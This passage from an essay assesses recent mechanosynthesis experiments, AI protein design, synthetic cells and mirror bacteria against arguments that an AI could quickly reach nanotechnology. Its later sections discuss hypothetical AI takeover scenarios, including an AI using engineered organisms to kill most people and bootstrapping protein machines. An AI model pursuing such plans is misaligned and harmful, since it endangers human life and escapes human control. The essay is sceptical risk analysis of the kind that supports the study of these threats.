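6. When something does change, they move the probe over an unused molecule nearby and use that to inspect the result.

With the voltage at zero, tunnelling electrons can't be driving the reaction. The push drives it instead, as heat does in ordinary chemistry. The fragment is then attached to both the tool and the build site, so the outcome depends on which bonds break as the surfaces separate. If the bond to the tool breaks, the fragment stays on the build site, but if bonds within the build site break, the tool carries away an atom.

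### Removing one hydrogen atom

The December experiment was the simplest case, at about 4 K (4 degrees above absolute zero). The team calculated that a hydrogen atom binds more strongly to the tool's carbon than to silicon, by about 190 kilojoules per mole. When the tool and the silicon are far apart, an energy barrier keeps the hydrogen where it is. The barrier shrinks as they approach each other and finally disappears, so the atom can cross even in extreme cold.

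The tool removed exactly one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. In the other trial, it apparently broke between two approaches, and the next push went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area. The paper's supplement shows that only 20 of the 27 atoms were the ones the researchers had aimed at. When they then removed a second atom to make a matching pair of bare sites, all 24 trials removed a single atom, but 3 removed the wrong one. Multiplying the rates for hitting the right atom, 20 in 28 and 21 in 24, gives a correct pair about five times in eight.

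The reaction was therefore more reliable than the aim. Barrera and colleagues describe these as figures from early testing. Some misses are easy to fix, since scanning can move an empty site to the neighbouring silicon atom.

### Adding carbon

In May 2026 the company reported adding atoms, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026). The team again worked at 4 K on silicon covered with hydrogen. The silicon atoms on this surface form rows with troughs between them. The team first used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough, then pressed an activated tool against the gap. The tool's carbon pair bonded to one silicon atom. When the team pulled the tool back, the bond between the carbon and the tool's germanium atom broke, and the loose end of the pair swung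 over and bonded to the silicon atom on the other side of the trough.

The pairs stayed in place for days to weeks. The team placed nine pairs (18 carbon atoms) in the shape of an X, using a fresh tool for each. They also pressed a tool against a pair they had already placed, which formed a new carbon–carbon bond and produced a chain of four atoms. Making two such chains side by side took four transfers.

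| Transfer | Result if successful | Successes | Rate | Chance that all steps so far succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | One carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 93% |
| Second | Two pairs side by side | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91% |
| Third | One pair and one four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 83% |
| Fourth | Two four-atom chains | 27 of 32 | 84% | 70% |

In 9 of the 351 trials, the tool took a hydrogen atom from nearby instead of depositing its carbon. The team suggests that the tool may have bent sideways, the hydrogen may have tunnelled across, or the aim may have been off. Eleven outcomes were unexplained features that each appeared only once. The fourth transfer also repeatedly gave the same wrong product, probably because the new carbon bonded to the finished chain beside it. This kind of failure is a concern for larger structures, because a reactive fragment has more places to bond on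 a crowded workpiece.

The microscope doesn't identify elements or bonds directly, so the team had to infer what it had made. The tool's images change in a consistent way when it loses its carbon, and the new features on the surface resemble simulated images. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) provided a cross-check in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*. They put acetylene, a gas with two carbon and two hydrogen atoms per molecule, on bare silicon and stripped off the hydrogen with electrons from an ordinary metal tip. This produced the same kinds of feature as the carbon pairs, although they saw it happen in only six cases with tunnelling electrons. The four-atom chain has no such cross-check. Its identification depends on the tool's behaviour and on calculation, and the real image lacks one detail of the simulated one, which Cowie and colleagues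 attribute to limited resolution.

All of these papers come from one company. *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*, a conference abstract by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, lists the August and December 2025 papers as submitted for peer review. Thanabalasingam's *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (2026), the programme entry for a talk on 25 June, also lists the December paper as submitted. No other laboratory appears to have repeated the experiments. Doing so would require the custom-made molecules and a modified microscope, and the company treats the data behind its June 2026 paper as intellectual property, though it will consider academic requests. The results are plausible and the papers report failures in detail, but an outside replication would be stronger evidence than another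 paper from the same group.

### Changing one atom in the tool

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026) shows how much the outcome depends on the build site. When the team used the same tool on silicon without the hydrogen layer, it left its carbon in only 107 of 197 trials. Very often it pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers could rarely make a chosen arrangement that needed more than about five steps.

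In the team's model, the carbon–germanium and carbon–silicon bonds differ in strength by only about 3 kilojoules per mole, less than 1 per cent of either, so calculation had not settled in advance which would break. Cowie and colleagues found by experiment that the carbon–germanium bond nearly always broke first on the hydrogen-covered surface.

The team then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule had fewer ways to attach. The new tool pulled out silicon in all 63 trials at 4 K and all 100 trials at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and never left carbon behind. The researchers used it to remove about ten silicon atoms in an L shape.

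This is probably the best evidence so far that chemists can design tools for particular reactions. But even with no failures in 163 trials, the true failure rate could still be around 2 per cent, and a tool that failed that often would complete 100 steps without a failure only about 13 per cent of the time. The score also reflects only which reaction took place, even if other atoms moved. In some cases a single press dislodged a second silicon atom and left it loose on the surface.

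### What the success rates imply

Multiplying the success rates of the four carbon transfers gives about a 70 per cent chance that all four succeed. This figure is uncertain because the later rates come from fairly few trials. Using the low end of the 95 per cent range for every step gives about 45 per cent, and using the high end gives about 86 per cent. Each rate also counts only trials that began with the right starting structure, so it leaves out the work of preparing the bare sites and finding good tools.

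Longer sequences are much less likely to succeed. If each placement works 93 per cent of the time, nine in a row succeed about half the time, and 100 in a row succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. For an even chance of completing 100 steps, each step would have to work 99.3 per cent of the time. Drexler's manipulator arm has about four million atoms, so building it two atoms at a time would take two million steps, and an even chance of finishing would require a failure rate below about one in 2.9 million steps.

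Nobody would build that way, because the microscope can check each step before the next one starts. A failure that leaves the site unharmed costs only another try, and 100 steps at 93 per cent would take about 108 attempts. The number that matters is then how often a failure does damage that nobody can repair. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *f* is the share of failures that ruin the workpiece, the chance of eventually getting through one step is

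*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

assuming that a repaired site is as good as new. The effect over 100 steps, with *p* at 93 per cent, is large.

| Share of failures that ruin the workpiece | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| All | 0.07% |
| Half | 2.5% |
| One in ten | 47% |
| One in a hundred | 93% |

So checking and repair could make structures of a hundred steps practical with present tools, but they don't solve the problem for a machine with millions of atoms. For an even chance of completing a million steps with the same tools, fewer than about one failure in 100,000 could be beyond repair. A builder could get around this by making small blocks, throwing away the bad ones and joining the rest, much as Drexler's factory would. But that requires a way to lift a block off the surface and attach it to another, which the Ottawa experiments have not included.

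The repairs so far are modest. When a press left a loose silicon atom on the surface, Blue, Morin and their colleagues used another tool to pick it up, and they call this a preliminary form of error correction. MacLean and colleagues found that voltage pulses can turn a carbon pair from one position to another, and they think this might help fix pairs that land the wrong way. Fuller repairs would also need a tool to remove unwanted carbon and one to put back hydrogen taken by mistake. Some errors may also be hard to recognise, like the eleven unexplained features.

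### The distance to a nanofactory

The papers don't state how long a transfer takes, but the number of images allows a rough estimate. In the hydrogen example, the researchers needed seven images: one at the start, one after removing the iodine, one with a fresh tool, and one after each of four approaches. If an image takes five minutes, a reasonable guess for a microscope of this kind, one reaction takes about 35 minutes. The real figure might be several times higher or lower, but that would hardly affect the comparison with Drexler's designs.

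| | Ottawa experiments | Drexler's designs |
|---|---|---|
| Time per operation | About half an hour (estimate) | Under a millionth of a second |
| Failures when adding material | 3–16% | One in 10<sup>8</sup> for a small assembler, one in 10<sup>15</sup> for a mature factory |
| Temperature | 4 K for adding carbon, 77 K for removing silicon | About 300 K |
| Largest carbon product | 18 atoms in separate pairs; longest chain 4 atoms | Kilograms, at about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms each |
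| Tools | A fresh molecule for each transfer | Reloaded and used again |

At the estimated speed, one microscope running continuously and without errors would take about 130 years to place four million carbon atoms, the number in Drexler's arm. A million microscopes running in parallel would place about 1,000 atoms a second, while one of Drexler's devices would perform a million operations a second.

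Much of the half hour is spent taking images and deciding what to do next, and software could help with both. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision. An automated system could run all night and might learn to work with fewer images. But even at one transfer a second, the Ottawa method would be a million times slower than Drexler's device. Closing the rest of the gap would require much smaller moving parts, because a large, heavy scanner can't make a million accurate strokes a second.

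Temperature is a less obvious obstacle. By the formula for thermal spread, a part shakes about nine times as far at room temperature as at 4 K, but only twice as far as at 77 K, so by that measure the silicon tool is already fairly close to factory conditions. The greater difficulty is making the intended reaction happen instead of an unwanted one. To hold thermal errors to one in 10<sup>15</sup>, the unwanted reaction's energy barrier must be higher than the intended one's by 86 kilojoules per mole at room temperature, but by only about 22 at 77 K and about 1 at 4 K. A reaction that seems reliable in the cold may therefore be unreliable in a warm factory. Heat is unlikely to explain failure rates of 3 to 16 per cent at 4 K, so better aim and stiffer tools might reduce them a good deal.

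The products are also far from diamond's three-dimensional lattice. The Ottawa carbon atoms sit in pairs or short chains that lie across a trough, with both ends fixed to the silicon. To make even a small diamond block, the researchers would have to build upwards and sideways, using tools that add carbon in other forms and put hydrogen on the finished surfaces. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary for people interested in cryonics, says that conference abstracts point to carbon groups containing hydrogen as the next stage. These groups have a distinct front and back, so a tool would have to control which way they face.

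### Which objections the results answer

These experiments refute Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection as a general claim. A tool held a reactive carbon fragment, carried it to a chosen site and released it there more than nine times in ten, without water or an enzyme. "Fat fingers" did not prevent this either, because one molecule on each side was enough. The experiments also somewhat weaken his later argument that an arm controls too few of the dimensions in which atoms can move. The probe moved only straight in and out during the reaction, and the shapes of the molecule and the surface guided the rest of the motion.

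It is still unclear whether very few reactions will work reliably, as he suspected. Four have succeeded so far: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding a carbon pair to silicon, and adding a carbon pair to another carbon pair. The Nanofactory Collaboration's plan for diamond had 65 reaction sequences. The Ottawa group has improved one reaction by changing the tool and another by preparing the surface differently. This is encouraging, but each improvement took laboratory work on that specific reaction.

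A biography of Allis on Somewhereville credits the company with "resolving a feasibility debate" more than three decades old. This is true of the narrow question of whether machinery can guide covalent chemistry to a chosen site. But the debate was also about whole factories, and the experiments don't address Jones's doubts about friction, sticking and the combined shaking of many small parts, because their only moving machinery is a large microscope. Biostasis more carefully treats the results as strong support for Drexler on the chemistry, and lists tool reloading, automation, parallel operation, useful three-dimensional products and independent replication among the work still to be done.

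The experiments matter to the argument about AI mainly as evidence on whether present tools can lead to strong nanotechnology. They make a direct route through hard materials, without proteins, more credible than it was in 2024. But bootstrapping, which means using crude tools to build better ones, has not begun. Chemists make the tool molecules in flasks, the probes are made by etching and heating, and no structure built by mechanosynthesis has yet been used to build another. Reloading spent tools would be a useful start, since the present method uses up a molecule of about 50 atoms for every two carbon atoms it places.

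## What engineered biology can do and where it stops

Biology already has tools that build more tools, which the Ottawa experiments lack. Cells use ribosomes to make parts for new ribosomes. A bacterial ribosome adds roughly ten to twenty amino acids a second to a growing protein, or a few hundred atoms a second, while the Ottawa microscope needs about half an hour to place two atoms. Weak nanotechnology mostly consists of giving cells' machinery new instructions, and researchers have become much better at writing them since 2020.

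### What living things already prove

Algae come closest to the replicators in the AI argument. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an alga can be a solar-powered factory about a micrometre wide, and the fastest photosynthetic microbes double in a few hours. They take their carbon from carbon dioxide. Their genetic instructions take up almost no space, since DNA can hold about 215 petabytes (215 million gigabytes) per gram, according to *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*.

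People can already program ribosomes. Ribosomes work in much the same way in bacteria, fruit flies and porcupines, so a gene from one species will often work in another. Drug companies have used bacteria to make human insulin since the 1980s. Proteins can also help make hard materials that are not mostly protein, such as bone and wood. A redwood builds a hundred-metre trunk mostly out of air and water.

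But no organism combines all of these abilities. Algae multiply quickly but make little except more algae, and a redwood makes tonnes of strong material but takes centuries. An organism that grew as fast as algae, produced as much material as a redwood and made as many kinds of product as a factory would be new. One commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong* suggests that an AI could breed fast-growing animals and steer them through microwave antennae, so they wouldn't need to be clever. That might solve the problem of control, but the animals would still have to be able to make something the AI needed.

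### Predicting and designing proteins

A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, but for about fifty years nobody could reliably calculate the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, largely solved this problem for single proteins in 2020, often predicting shapes to within about the width of an atom. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong* concluded that one of the hardest problems in synthetic biology had turned out to be far easier than anyone expected. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable collection of data, so AlphaFold is only weak evidence that AI could make similar progress in mechanosynthesis.

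Designing a protein means working backwards from a shape or a task to an amino acid sequence. A chain of 80 amino acids has about 10<sup>104</sup> possible sequences, far too many to search. *Automated and modular protein binder design with BinderFlow* explains that generative models avoid this search by learning from known proteins and proposing new ones directly. To design a binder (a protein that sticks to a chosen target), researchers typically use one model to generate a backbone that fits the target and another to choose a sequence that should fold into it. They then use a structure predictor to discard unpromising designs, and make and test the rest in the laboratory.

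Before these methods, success rates were generally below 1 per cent, and below 0.01 per cent for some targets, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* describes a large open competition that has since tested the newer tools. Teams from 42 countries submitted 12,000 binders for a protein found on certain white blood cells. Each binder had to serve as the sensor in a CAR-T therapy, which equips a patient's immune cells to find and kill cancer cells. In the first screen, 707 designs (5.9 per cent) made the immune cells multiply in response to the target. Team success rates ranged from 0.6 to 38.4 per cent.

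If each design succeeds independently with probability *p*, the number needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*).

| Source of the success rate | Rate | Designs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Older methods, difficult target | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| Older methods, easier target | 1% | about 300 |
| Competition average | 5.9% | 50 |
| Best team in the competition | 38.4% | 7 |

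One laboratory can easily test 50 designs. A machine with many new parts is harder to develop, especially if nobody can test the parts separately. At the competition's average success rate, finding ten working proteins one at a time would take about 170 tests. If the only test were whether all ten worked together, about one set in two trillion would pass.

Success rates also depend on what counts as success. *AlphaDesign* reports that 39.1 per cent of its 50-amino-acid binders passed the standard computer checks but only 6 per cent passed a stricter set, and both figures come from calculation alone. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* reports that designs can fail in the laboratory because cells make too little of the protein, or because it clumps together or folds into the wrong shape. Designs made mostly of helices tend to succeed more often than those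 with many flat sheets or those that have to perform a function. Even a good binder may not make a good therapy, and *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* draws on 1,758 binding proteins to work out what else a CAR-T sensor needs.

AI can also design very small genomes. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of about 300 designs worked. These viruses use their host's ribosomes and energy supply, so they need only around a dozen genes, while a free-living bacterium needs hundreds.

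### DNA as a building material

DNA is much easier to design with than protein, because A pairs with T and C pairs with G. In 2006 Paul Rothemund used this rule to introduce DNA origami, a method of folding DNA into chosen shapes. He mixed a single strand about 7,000 letters long with some 200 short "staple" strands, each of which matched separate stretches of the long strand and pulled them together. He heated the mixture, and as it cooled, billions of copies of the shape formed at once, each about 100 nanometres across.

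Researchers can attach proteins, dyes or metal particles to chosen staples, so origami can hold them at specific positions. They have also made moving parts, including boxes with lids and, in 2022, a rotary motor that runs on an alternating electric field. Such structures could provide the frame for the kind of soft machine Drexler proposed in 2015.

The pegs on an origami board are usually about 6 nanometres apart, some 40 times the length of a carbon–carbon bond. The board can therefore hold molecules near each other, but it can't determine which atoms bond. It is also floppy and needs salty water to hold its shape. It doesn't copy itself, so somebody has to supply the strands and fold them.

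### Building a cell from parts

Nobody yet understands even the simplest cell completely. The smallest genome that supports a bacterium growing by itself in the laboratory has 452 protein-coding genes, and SynBioBeta, an industry site, reports that about 90 of them have no known function. Biologists could find this genome without knowing what each gene does because they removed genes from a natural bacterium and kept the ones it couldn't live without.

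Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, works in the opposite direction and assembles cells from known parts. In July 2026 her team and Aaron Engelhart's team announced SpudCell, a fatty bubble containing seven rings of DNA totalling about 90,000 letter pairs. The University of Minnesota's *World’s first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) describes how it feeds, grows, copies its genome and divides. Natural cells usually divide with the help of an internal scaffold, but SpudCell crowds proteins onto its surface until the membrane splits. The researchers also made a variant that produced more of the protein SpudCell uses for feeding, and it outcompeted the original within five generations.

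Like Drexler's nanofactory and unlike an alga, SpudCell still needs somebody to keep supplying it. It feeds by merging with smaller bubbles that the researchers have filled with enzymes and ribosomes, according to Lab Manager's *Synthetic Cell System Integrates Growth, Genome Replication, and Division*. It can't make its own ribosomes, the most complicated parts it uses. After five rounds of division the cells are "limping along", Engelhart told Scientific American, possibly because their ribosomes are spread too thin.

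Other groups have worked on different parts of the problem. *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* describes a system that both copies DNA and makes membrane molecules. In *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes*, researchers disabled the genomes of bacteria, then revived the cells by putting in a synthetic genome. A synthetic genome still needs a cell with working machinery to read it.

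The pace of this research is evidence of how quickly an AI could do the same work. According to Quanta Magazine, Adamala was already aiming to build a dividing synthetic cell when she started her laboratory in 2016, so it took ten years. She also says that some techniques were so hard to explain that collaborators had to fly in for demonstrations. An AI that had read every published paper would not have known how to perform them.

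### Water, heat and silicon

All known cells need liquid water to grow, and the most heat-tolerant microbes stop growing at around 122 °C, while industry can use furnaces to reach much higher temperatures. AI-designed proteins can stay folded at about 122 °C, but a cell also needs its membranes, its DNA and thousands of reactions to keep working.

Cells also make a narrow range of materials, mainly proteins, fats, sugars and their polymers, and minerals such as those in bone and shell. Some microbes can deposit small particles of metal. But aluminium in water quickly forms an oxide on its surface, so an organism building an aluminium part atom by atom would probably produce oxide all the way through.

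Adamala is more ambitious about what biology might eventually make. She told Science News, in *No, SpudCells aren’t alive*, that ultimate success would mean "all the atoms we’re moving in our economy are moved with biology". Cells built from scratch might use amino acids that evolution never used, or grow materials that factories now synthesise. That would considerably widen the range of products, but the cells would still need water and moderate temperatures.

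Computer chips are the most important gap in what engineered biology can make for an AI. A modern chip needs an almost perfect silicon crystal, precisely placed impurities and many layers of metal wiring. Some algae build intricate shells of silica, but silica is an oxide of silicon and an electrical insulator. To turn it into silicon, factories heat it with carbon to about 2,000 °C. One commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong* thinks synthetic biology's biggest drawback for an AI is that it offers no obvious way to make GPUs.

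There are partial ways around this. In 2020 researchers used DNA to line up carbon nanotubes for transistors, although the nanotubes and the metal contacts came from conventional processes. Biology also grows a very good computer, the brain, but neurons are slow, and nobody knows how to transfer a trained AI model into living tissue. An organism might be able to grow a chip, but an AI would have to invent the method, whereas it could copy the method for growing algae.

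### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have all its chiral molecules reversed.

Reversing a molecule doesn't change the strength of its bonds, so a mirror bacterium would be no tougher or more heat-tolerant than an ordinary one. It would be weak nanotechnology by the definition used here. Evolution could not have produced it from existing life, because all the cell's molecules would have had to switch at once. Yudkowsky's argument about changes that help only in combination therefore applies even to a design that needs no diamond.

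In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) summarises their reasoning. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, as do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. These defences might all fail against a mirror bacterium, which could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment as an invasive species. Most antibiotics would not work either. New drugs and vaccines might protect some people, but nobody could treat every wild species.

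Some of the people giving this warning had wanted to build such a cell. Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards one around 2018. Because they gave up their own goal, it is hard to dismiss the warning as an attack by outsiders.

Critics doubt that a mirror bacterium would do well in the wild. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects it to be at a "gross competitive disadvantage", according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Much of the food that natural bacteria eat would have the wrong handedness for it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* accepts this but argues that freedom from viruses and predators could make up for the lost nutrients. Nobody knows which effect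 would be larger, and the most direct test would be to create the organism.

The immune system might also do better than the warning suggests. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, point out that some ordinary bacteria have coats containing mirror-image amino acids, and that animals can make antibodies against them. They add that the stronger response directed by T cells would probably fail, because it depends on cutting the invader's proteins into pieces, and the body's enzymes can't cut mirror proteins. They say mirror microbes might already exist unnoticed, in which case the biosphere may be able to cope with them, but that there is no evidence of this. They conclude that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

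Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China and declares competing interests, is the main dissenter about timing. Zhu (2025) writes that a mirror organism is "well beyond the reach of present-day science". His group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a cell has hundreds to thousands of different components. He also thinks the sugars on a mirror bacterium's surface might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins do. WHO estimates that the ability to make mirror bacteria is at least a decade away. According to The Straits Times, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that an AI more capable than any at the start of 2026 could shorten that time considerably.

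Zhu thinks a moratorium on the underlying research would be premature. He proposes waiting for a checkpoint, the first self-replicating cell of normal handedness built from biological parts, and says there would still be time to regulate afterwards. SpudCell, announced ten months later, came much closer to the checkpoint but did not reach it, since it can't make its own machinery. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reject this kind of adaptive approach. They argue that there are few reliable early warning signs and that containment might already be impossible by the first successful experiment.

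Other specialists are less certain. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a live poll of 125 people, many of them in biosafety or federal oversight. When the organisers asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36 per cent answered "don't know", 34 per cent chose "very" or "extremely" risky, and nobody chose "not risky at all".

Governments have started to act before the science is settled. A July 2026 US policy, published by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR, 2026), bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It also sets up a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). There is no binding global ban on creating mirror organisms, and funding rules don't cover most private work.

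The objections make a catastrophe less certain, but they don't show that it is unlikely. The case for avoiding mirror bacteria doesn't depend on certainty, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. Mirror bacteria also matter to the argument about AI, because they make it less reassuring that natural microbes have multiplied for billions of years without displacing everything else. Those microbes evolved alongside viruses, predators and immune systems that could recognise them.

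### Harm without self-sufficiency

Weak nanotechnology could therefore contribute to mass harm without outperforming biology. An organism that spreads by itself makes most of its own copies, so an attacker would not need a large industry to produce it. This applies to engineered diseases in general, and mirror bacteria are the most extreme case.

An attack of this kind would be harder to control than the one in Yudkowsky's scenario, in which machines all over the world strike at the same moment. Living things spread unevenly and mutate. If a built-in timer slowed an organism's growth even slightly, any mutant that had lost the timer would have an advantage, and SpudCell showed how fast a better-growing variant can take over. People in isolated places might also have time to protect themselves.

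Weak nanotechnology would also leave an AI without a replacement for human industry. Algae can store sunlight as fuel, but turning the fuel into electricity takes turbines, copper wire, transformers and people to repair them. An AI that used engineered biology to kill most people would lose the workers who run power stations and chip factories, and would probably stop running soon afterwards. A dependent AI would therefore have a reason not to attack if its goals required it to keep running. That reason would disappear if robots could do the workers' jobs.

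## Whether an AI could reach strong nanotechnology quickly

An AI might also use engineered biology to build strong nanotechnology. In the usual version of the rapid-attack argument, the AI designs proteins that form a simple machine, which builds a better one, and so on for a few rounds. This idea is older than the worry about AI, but Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could complete the process in about a week.

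### The route through proteins

Drexler (1981) set out the route in *Molecular engineering*. He argued that designing a protein to fold predictably is easier than predicting how a natural protein will fold, which nobody could do at the time. Natural selection keeps any protein that folds well enough, even if it is barely stable, so natural proteins accumulate changes that make their folding hard to predict. An engineer can pick only sequences that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10<sup>1300</sup> possible sequences. If only one in 10<sup>700</sup> folded predictably, there would still be about 10<sup>600</sup> to choose from.

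Cells contain rough equivalents of struts, cables, motors, bearings and clamps. Drexler inferred that engineers could combine such parts into protein machines that hold reactive molecules in position. These machines would build a second generation from compact structures covalently bonded in three dimensions. The second generation would not need water or mild temperatures, so it could use much more reactive chemicals.

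Drexler wrote that a sceptic would apparently have to argue that protein design will stay infeasible indefinitely, that proteins can't form complex machines, or that protein machines can't build the second generation. Researchers have since learned to design proteins, and cells are full of complex protein machines, but after 45 years it is still unknown whether such machines can build the second generation. Drexler thought they could because chemists already make a huge range of covalent structures, and a machine that chose the site of each reaction should be able to make more. This is a reason to believe the second generation can be built, but it doesn't indicate how long that would take. Drexler warned twice in the paper that it would be foolish to play down the time and effort involved.

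His claim that thermal vibrations in typical structures are small enough for atomic precision now looks too optimistic, because an arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre vibrates by more than the length of a bond. His 2015 design for a soft machine avoids this problem by letting the building blocks drift into place.

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that can work out how proteins fold and obtains made-to-order proteins that assemble into a crude wet machine. This machine, a little like a ribosome, takes instructions from outside. The AI uses it to build a more sophisticated machine, and continues until it has molecular nanotechnology. He guessed that this might take about a week once the AI could solve the folding problem. A week would feel like roughly 19,000 years to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. Yudkowsky presented the scenario as invented,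 and expected a smarter planner to find a better route.

In the shorter 2022 version in *AGI Ruin*, the proteins form a "first-stage nanofactory", which builds the final machines. Another version has three generations of machine before the diamondoid one. The number of generations greatly affects the timing, and nobody has worked out what each of them would be.

| Stage | What it must deliver | What researchers have shown | What nobody knows |
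|---|---|---|---|
| Designed proteins | Parts that fold and bind as planned | Many working designs, though most still fail | How to get a full set of moving parts right the first time |
| First machine, in water | Reactive molecules held in chosen places, on outside instructions | A molecular arm that carries a cargo from one site to another; DNA structures that move | Whether a soft machine can build accurately |
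| Second machine | Stiff non-protein parts, made to a design | Enzymes that help make lignin and bone | Which reactions would work, and whether the parts would fit together |
| Dry machine | Mechanosynthesis away from water | Four reactions, using a large microscope | How a machine built in water could set up a dry workshop |
| Factory | Parts for more factories | Nothing yet | Nearly everything |

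Yudkowsky often points out that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that fewer have asked since AlphaFold. The critics were wrong about that step. But six years after AlphaFold, nobody has built the first machine in the table, which suggests that most of the difficulty comes after folding. To design a machine, an AI would have to predict what the machine's proteins do to other molecules, which is harder than predicting their shapes. AlphaFold is not a general intelligence, so the lack of a machine so far does not refute the claim that a superintelligence could build one.

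Ben Snodin noted in 2022 that nobody had yet used large protein structures to position molecules for assembly. The molecular arm in the table uses changes in acidity to move one complex organic molecule, but it doesn't build anything.

The physicist titotal questions whether a biological machine would help. A wobbly protein robot seems a worse holder for a reactive tool than a computer-controlled microscope, and it wouldn't stop two tools from sticking together. The best reply is that a test tube can hold trillions of copies of a protein machine, whereas the Ottawa microscope performs one operation in about half an hour. With trillions of copies, an AI could tolerate a high failure rate if it had a way to sort good products from bad. But more copies wouldn't stop water from destroying many of the most useful reactive tools.

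The If Anyone Builds It supplement argues that genomes could almost certainly produce tiny arms that manipulate individual atoms, but that such arms would be unlikely to evolve because an unfinished arm is useless. It adds that the arm might be much smaller than Drexler's, which has millions of atoms, since a later atom-by-atom sketch of a similar device needed only 2,596. A smaller arm would be easier to build, but the 2,596-atom device, like Drexler's arm, is only a design.

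### Why it might go quickly

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence running on existing computer hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, it could do 27 years of thinking in a day. The reading, planning, arguing and writing up that take human researchers a lot of time would take it almost none.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also argues that a superintelligence would get more out of its experiments. It could run many complicated tests at once. The effects would be hard to separate, but a very fast mind could do so in less time than separate tests would take. The AI could also build devices that make later experiments faster. For example, it could ask a laboratory for one bacterium that produces a whole set of drugs instead of requesting each drug separately. A bacterium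 that responded to radio signals could take instructions much faster than human staff.

*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, an introductory answer to the same question, adds that theory can partly replace experiment. People often use only a small part of the information in their data, so a discovery could take fewer experiments than they needed. An AI could also simulate some experiments, as long as the physics is known and the calculation doesn't require too much computing power.

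Much of this is plausible. Human research is wasteful, and an AI that carefully read every published result would probably find discoveries that specialists have missed. Faster tools would help less at the start, because someone has to develop them first. For example, developing a bacterium that makes many drugs on command would itself take a series of experiments.

### Ten months on diamond

titotal (2023), in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, investigated how research on the last part of the route had gone. "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's phrase for the final machines. The closest real research that titotal could find was the Nanofactory Collaboration's work on diamond mechanosynthesis. Nearly everyone in that group worked on theory, and Philip Moriarty led the only experimental team.

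Moriarty told titotal by email that his team had spent ten months on diamond and got only "a few, poorly resolved" microscope images. When working on silicon, an operator can often restore a damaged microscope tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the operator has to move the tip to a metal sample, restore it there and bring it back. A good, clean diamond surface also takes much more work to prepare than a silicon one. The team switched to silicon after about a year.

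Years of calculations about the best tool for diamond were of little use, because nobody could see whether an atom had landed. titotal thinks a theorist would easily miss a problem like this and only a specialist could have predicted it. Silicon was easier to work with but still frustrating. Moriarty had earlier written that he had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip.

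titotal guessed that, at the 2023 rate of research, nanofactories of Drexler's kind were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Moriarty also thought that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. In the 33 years since researchers first positioned single atoms with a microscope, he pointed out, nobody had used one to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

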